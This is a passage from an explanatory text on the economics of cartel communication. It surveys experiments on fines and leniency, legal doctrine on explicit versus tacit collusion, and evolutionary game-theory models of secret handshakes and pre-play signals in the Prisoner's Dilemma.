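| **Average price overall** | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| **Members who undercut the agreed price** | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |

Fines prevented many cartels but made the rest more effective, so the average price rose slightly (significant only at the 10% level). Leniency prevented more cartels and brought the average price back to its level when talk was legal. Only rewards pushed the average price clearly below that level.

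Part of the reason the surviving cartels charged more may be that fines kept liars out. When talk was legal, 27% of people who had just formed a cartel set a price of 4 or less, which suggests that they had talked only to exploit their partner. With fines or leniency, about 16% did. But the fine was too small to keep out all liars. Each member of a pair that talks once and never reports expects to pay about 85 points in fines, while somebody who undercuts a trusting partner gains 196. Even among people who didn't cheat at once, prices were higher with fines, so keeping liars out doesn't fully explain the higher prices.

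Fines also gave victims a new way to punish cheats. A victim could report the cartel and have both members fined, and 29% of those whose partner had undercut them did so, even though they lost 200 points themselves. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, average cartel prices in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. People reported cheats even when they met a new partner every round and had no future cooperation with the cheat to protect, so anger explains these reports better than strategy does. Reporting may be a more credible threat than a price war because talking things over afterwards can't undo it.

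With leniency, people who cheated usually reported the cartel in the same round, before their partner could retaliate. Pairs almost never formed a cartel again after such a betrayal, and their prices stayed near the competitive level. The prospect of permanently losing the relationship may have deterred cheating in the remaining cartels. With rewards for reporting, people formed cartels mainly to betray their partners, and in 118 of 120 cartels at least one member reported in the first period.

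### When the wording is the offence

In that experiment, agreeing to talk was the offence, so people had no reason to choose their words carefully. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2022), in *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion*, let the content of the talk affect the penalty. Groups of three firms played at least 25 rounds and could chat freely for a minute before each round from the second onward. In the version with sanctions, a fourth participant acted as the competition authority. After a random 10% draw or a report by one of the firms, this person read the chats and prices, decided whether there had been a cartel, and set the fines. A competition lawyer judged every market independently, and the authorities earned more when their decisions matched the lawyer's.

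| | No sanctions | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Extent of cartels, in the lawyer's judgment** | 95% | 33% |
| **Average price (3 competitive, 9 best joint price)** | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| **Share of chat explicitly about fixing prices** | 32% | 9% |
| **Share of chat hinting at higher prices** | 4% | 10% |

As soon as firms could talk, the average price rose from 6.3 to 8.5 without sanctions but stayed at 6.0 with them. Firms facing sanctions replaced talk of specific prices with hints, such as invented excuses for a price rise. The hints did not help, and prices tended to be lower in markets where people hinted more. Among groups with sanctions, the average price was 7.0 for those that talked more explicitly and 6.3 for the others. Groups more determined to collude may also have spoken more openly, so this comparison doesn't prove that explicit talk raised prices. Andres and colleagues estimate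 that the loss of explicit talk accounts for about 18% of the effect of sanctions (p = 0.09).

Sanctions lowered prices here, whereas fines alone raised them slightly in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that free chat without sanctions already kept prices so high here that fines had almost no room to raise them. Bigoni and colleagues' participants could exchange only numbers, and more than half of them cheated when talk was legal. Sanctions also made people vague here, while in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment a pair that risked the fine could still name a price.

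In *Communicating Cartel Intentions*, Andres and Bruttel (2024) separated the effect of talking from the effect of being willing to talk. Pairs of firms set prices for ten rounds without talking, then each said whether it wanted to talk, and they played ten more rounds. In some versions of the experiment, the chat opened regardless of their answers. Chat alone raised prices. Prices rose to the level that maximised joint profit if the firms also saw that both had wanted to talk, but the chat had no effect if they saw that the wish was not mutual. A firm that agrees to a meeting that may lead to a fine therefore seems to reveal something about its intentions before anybody has mentioned a price. Willingness to talk was not enough, though, because prices rose only when firms explicitly discussed them.

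### Cartels outside the laboratory

Real cartels seem to use talk for much more than a single promise. In a 2001 article, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from the frequent meetings of the Sugar Institute, an association of American cane-sugar refiners that operated from the late 1920s until the courts ruled against it in the 1930s. They report that the Institute standardised terms of sale, rather than setting prices directly, so that secret price cuts would be easier to see. The refiners used meetings to interpret the rules, explain actions that might look like cheating, and decide whether cheating had occurred. Some cheated, but the others retaliated only mildly. This looks more like Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs, who forgave bad signals after talking, than like grim trigger.

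Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2011) explain a different practice in cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins. Members reported their sales to each other, and firms that had sold more than their share compensated those that had sold less. The reports were cheap talk, and a firm that had oversold had an incentive to understate its sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz derive conditions under which honest reports and the resulting payments form an equilibrium. In Awaya and Krishna's model, talk makes cooperation possible by letting players compare noisy signals, which gives a related reason why such cartels would risk meeting.

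The effects of actual leniency policies are harder to measure, because nobody can count undetected cartels. Bigoni and colleagues cite two studies. Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the American policy of 1993 probably reduced cartel formation, while Steffen Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence from the European programme of 1996. The main surprise in the laboratory was that surviving cartels charged more, and neither researcher could observe whether this also happened in real markets.

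### Why the law punishes the agreement and not the price

Firms can keep prices high without discussing it if each expects the others to match any price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and they call it explicit collusion when the firms have an agreement. In standard theory the two are the same equilibrium, because no court will enforce the agreement and the threat of a price war deters cheating equally well whether the firms discussed it or only understood it.

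Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, but high prices alone are not illegal. Andres and Bruttel describe how broadly courts define illegal collusion. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), an American court held that participating in a collusive plan, or even knowing of it without objecting, was enough for liability. In the *Lombard Club* case, the European court held that an agreement intended to fix prices is illegal even if it never affected prices. In *Eturas*, it held that a firm can be liable for passive participation unless it publicly distances itself or clearly objects.

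One reason for the distinction is practical. The American lawyer and economist Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court can order firms not to meet, but can't sensibly order a firm to set prices without considering how its rivals will react. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that tacit collusion is also a choice and that the law could punish it. Courts would then have to distinguish collusive prices from competitive ones, which is difficult if costs and demand are uncertain.

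Strategic uncertainty is also an economic reason. If the collusive equilibrium exists with or without talk but firms doubt each other, an explicit agreement can change which equilibrium they play. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, compared price competition with and without talk in markets of various sizes. Talk raised profits at every size, and most in medium-sized markets, plausibly because very small groups can often collude without talking and large ones struggle even with it. In a related experiment, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, point out that firms have less reason to form a cartel where tacit collusion is already easy. An authority that looks for cartels only in the markets best suited to collusion may therefore be looking in the wrong markets.

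What firms say also matters. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (*Communication and Market Sharing*, 2020) found that prices rose only slightly when firms could exchange verifiable information about past conduct, but substantially when they could send unverifiable messages about future conduct. Game theorists consider the unverifiable messages less credible, yet these did more harm to buyers, which supports laws that target communication itself.

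A ban on talk doesn't necessarily undo an understanding firms have already reached. Fonseca and Normann found that groups kept colluding after they could no longer communicate. In an experiment by Crede, such collusion was stronger when the earlier cartel had been more successful, and it disappeared when participants got new partners. Courts and victims often estimate the damage from a cartel by comparing its prices with those charged afterwards. If firms keep colluding without talking, that comparison understates the damage, and the most successful cartels pay too little. Crede suggests barring the managers involved from their posts, since that would separate people who have learned to trust each other.

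## Would players who cooperate after a signal spread through a population?

Cooperation could also spread without anyone reasoning about whether a promise is credible. In evolutionary game theory, each member of a large population follows a fixed strategy against randomly chosen partners. Strategies that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or other people copy them.

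A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it is a best reply to itself and earns more against any other best reply than that reply earns against itself. It is neutrally stable if it earns at least as much. A small group of newcomers, called mutants, dies out if the population's strategy is evolutionarily stable. If that strategy is only neutrally stable, the mutants may survive but cannot gain on the rest.

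### The secret handshake

Without talk, always defect is hard to displace because grim trigger earns more only if the share of players using it is already above p*, which is one third when S is 70 and four fifths when S is 0.

Arthur Robson proposed a way around this in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). His mutants send a free signal that nobody else uses, cooperate with anyone who sends it too, and defect against everyone else. The signal needs no prior meaning.

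If each pair plays only one round, these handshakers get 90 points from each other and 80 from the defectors, who get 80 from everybody. Even a tiny group of handshakers therefore earns slightly more than the defectors and grows. But a mimic, who sends the signal and then defects, gets 100 from a handshaker. Mimics take over, the signal no longer predicts cooperation, and everybody defects again.

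Another group can then start with a new signal. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied this cycle in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, using a signal that slightly reduces the sender's payoff. They found that players cooperate half the time on average as mutations become very rare, though in the published version they claim only that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time. In their simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods.

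The cycle depends on signals being easy to copy. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999) found that imitation leads to full cooperation when players can tell exactly which strategy an opponent uses.

Knowing something about a stranger's past may also be enough to sustain cooperation. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, consider one-round games in which each player sees a few of the partner's earlier moves against other people. They sketch an argument that a slightly costly handshake then leads to lasting cooperation if l is greater than g, and to endless cycles if g is greater than l. When l is greater, defecting gains more against a likely defector than against a likely cooperator, so players have reason to defect on partners with bad records. These records can then replace the handshake. In the example game, l is greater than g when S = 0, and the two are equal when S = 70.

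### What repetition does to mimics

If each pair plays the repeated game with δ = 0.75, handshakers can play grim trigger with each other. The expected totals are:

| | Against a handshaker | Against a mimic | Against a silent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handshaker** | 360 | 310 if S = 70, 240 if S = 0 | 320 |
| **Mimic** | 340 | 320 | 320 |
| **Silent defector** | 320 | 320 | 320 |

In a population of players who cooperate after a signal, a mimic now earns 340 points while everyone else earns 360, so mimics do worse. Robson concluded that the argument seems to make the evolution of cooperation in the repeated game "ultimately inevitable".

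Handshakers do better than mimics only if their share of the people who send the signal is above p*, however small that group is within the population. Mimics therefore do better if they make up more than two thirds of the signallers when S is 70, or more than a fifth when S is 0. This matters most at the beginning, when a few mimics could outnumber the first handshakers.

Simulations in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), where signals and responses to them evolve together, show a similar contrast between the two kinds of game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survived but remained vulnerable to exploitation. In the stag hunt, which is what the repeated game becomes when players choose only between grim trigger and always defect, nearly everyone ended up cooperating once the population passed a threshold.

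### When the signal is already taken

According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), Karl Wärneryd and Karl Schlag, among others, pointed out two obstacles to the handshake. The existing population may already use every message, or it may answer an unfamiliar message in a way that harms the sender.

Permanent defectors already hold everyone to the lowest payoff they can, so only players in a better equilibrium can use the second defence. Suppose everybody cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, which gives each player about 343 points, but defects permanently against anyone who sends an unfamiliar message. Handshakers then get only 320 points against the others, so they need to make up about 36% of the population before they do better than the others.

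Babbling can accidentally protect defectors. Suppose defectors send each of ten messages equally often and ignore the messages they receive. Handshakers who adopt one of the ten will cooperate with the one defector in ten who sends it. The handshakers then increase their share of the population only if they already make up more than about 3% of it when S is 70, or 17% when S is 0. More messages would lower these thresholds, but not to zero.

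### Drifting into cooperation

If nobody sends a message, the way a population would reply to it doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so that reply can change by chance. Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, show how this can remove bad equilibria. In their model, one player at a time may change strategy, and there is always some chance that it is a player with the lowest payoff. The player may switch to any strategy that does at least as well against the current population as their present one, including a strategy nobody uses, but never to a worse one.

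Suppose everyone in the example game says "hello" and then always defects. The process can go as follows:

1. Some players change their plans so that they would answer "hi" with grim trigger. This costs them nothing, because nobody says "hi".
2. By chance, everybody eventually has such a plan.
3. A player who says "hi" and plays grim trigger now gets 360 points instead of 320, and others follow.

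Unlike Robson's mutants, the first player to say "hi" doesn't need a group of fellow mutants. Kim and Sobel prove that the population always reaches the efficient outcome if the game has common interests, meaning one outcome is better for both players than every other. It then stays there, because any change would lower somebody's payoff. They warn that this could take a long time, and that the population could leave the efficient outcome if many people changed strategy at once.

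The example game has common interests if players can choose only grim trigger or always defect. The full repeated game does not, because always defecting against someone who always cooperates earns 400 points, more than the 360 from mutual cooperation. For games without common interests, Kim and Sobel find only that every efficient payoff keeps recurring. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, for example, one group drifts into answering an unused message with cooperation, the other group starts sending that message and defecting, and the first group goes back to defecting.

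Differences in preferences cause a similar problem. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) points out that people who already know their own preferences are unlikely to join a handshake that makes them worse off, even if it would be better on average. In Kartal and Müller's theory, some people dislike mutual cooperation, so they would have no reason to join.

### A slight preference for honesty

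Kim and Sobel need an unused message, which can appear by chance in their model. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, meaning and games*, derive one from a weak dislike of lying. Their players care about points first and prefer to be honest only when two choices earn exactly the same. The language must contain a precise promise for each action and a message that promises nothing.

Suppose all three messages were in use in the two-strategy version of the example game: "I will play grim trigger", "I will always defect" and "I promise nothing". In equilibrium, players would earn the same number of points whichever message they sent. Nobody would lie, because a liar could say "I promise nothing" instead and lose no points. So when someone who promised grim trigger met someone who announced defection, both would do as they said. But either player would do better by switching to the other's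 strategy, so this can't be an equilibrium. At least one message must therefore go unused, which means that replies to it can drift and mutants can use it as a handshake.

Demichelis and Weibull prove that in coordination games, where each action is the only best reply to itself, only the outcome with the highest payoff for both players is evolutionarily stable. This holds even for Aumann's stag hunt, in which a player who plans to hunt rabbits still wants the other to hunt stag. The result does not require honesty. Everybody could say "I will always defect" and then cooperate, because others would defect against anybody who said something else.

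Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, objects that the result depends on honesty mattering only as a tie-breaker. If players instead lose a small amount for lying, some bad outcomes become stable again. In Heller's example, players choose among three actions that earn each of them 3, 2 or 1 points if both choose the same one and nothing otherwise. In one bad outcome, they send each of four messages about equally often, then choose the worst action if their messages match and the middle one if they differ. Players average about 1.75 points instead of 3. A message that becomes more common leads to more matches and so earns less, which pushes the population back towards the even mix. A small penalty for lying only makes the less honest messages slightly rarer.

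The objection is less serious when players have only two actions. Heller notes that in this case, if many messages are available, only nearly efficient outcomes are stable, even if nobody minds lying. The two-strategy version of the example game therefore favours cooperation whether or not players mind lying. The theorem doesn't apply to the full repeated game, which isn't a coordination game because always cooperating does exactly as well against grim trigger as grim trigger does against itself.

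### Talk as protection against noise

When players see each other's moves only through private, noisy signals, equilibria that sustain cooperation without talk usually make players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Instability of Belief-Free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) shows that these equilibria are not evolutionarily stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Breitmoser's semi-grim strategy works on the same principle and illustrates the problem even without noise. In the example game with S = 70, a semi-grim player cooperates in the first round and then cooperates 95%, 51% or 6% of the time, depending on the previous round. This makes the partner indifferent, so a mutant who always defects gets about 356 points against a semi-grim player, the same as another semi-grim player would. Against a player who always defects, a semi-grim player gets only about 302 points, while another defector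 gets 320. Defectors therefore earn more on average however many of them there are.

Equilibria that mix grim trigger with always defect also fail Heller's test. They need a precise share of people to play grim trigger, and if that share falls, defecting becomes the better choice. Always defecting passes the test. Heller concludes that when players' errors are independent, it is the only stable equilibrium among those economists had proposed for the game without talk. If the signals are closely enough correlated, some cooperative equilibria of that game are also stable.

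Equilibria with honest reports are more stable. In those of Compte and of Kandori and Matsushima, players strictly prefer to cooperate when the equilibrium calls for it, but their own reports don't affect their own payoffs. Any mutant that does as well as the others must therefore make the same moves and can differ only in its reports, so it never earns more. Heller sketches this argument that such equilibria are neutrally stable. Dvorak and Fehrler point out that talking only before the first round does not have this effect.

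Heller left open whether a cooperative equilibrium without talk can be stable when errors are independent. If none can, firms that get poorly correlated signals of each other's prices would need to talk in order to collude, which would strengthen the case for laws against such talk.

### Why cooperation can still unravel

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, give a reason to doubt that cooperation would last once it spread. Without noise, no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable, though many are neutrally stable. They prove that if the continuation probability is high enough, any equilibrium can be undone in two steps. A mutant that does as well as the existing players drifts in, and its presence then gives a second mutant an advantage.

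Suppose everybody in the example game plays grim trigger and gets 360 points. People who cooperate unconditionally get the same, so their numbers can grow by chance. A defector gets 340 from a grim trigger player and 400 from an unconditional cooperator. Once more than a third of the population cooperates unconditionally, defectors earn more than anybody else and begin to spread.

Handshakers face the same danger, because unconditional cooperators can also send the signal and behave just like grim trigger players until somebody defects. A slight preference for honesty might help if people had to announce whether they would punish a defection, but in experiments they rarely mention punishment. Where reports don't affect the reporter's payoff, people who always report a good signal can also spread by drift among honest reporters, and defectors then go unpunished. Awaya's equilibrium is safer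 because a false report makes it more likely that the players' reports will disagree, and disagreement lowers the reporter's payoff.

Talk makes it easier for a population to leave defection. Without it, some defectors must first drift into a strategy of cooperating once their partner has done so. With S = 70, a mutant who opens with two rounds of cooperation gets 340 points against a player using that strategy and 302.5 against a permanent defector, and so does better than the defectors' 320 once nearly half the population uses it. With S = 0 and δ = 0.75, the mutant cannot do better than the defectors. A player who cooperates alone gets nothing in that round, and even if the partner then cooperated forever while the player defected, the total would be 0 + 0.75 × 400 = 300 points. The continuation probability would have to be above 0.8 for this to beat permanent defection.

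Sending an unused signal doesn't lower a player's payoff, so handshakers can invade at either value of S. Talk should therefore shorten periods of defection, most of all when S is 0, but it should not make periods of cooperation permanent. The share of time people cooperate would depend on how often new signals, mimics and overly trusting cooperators appear.
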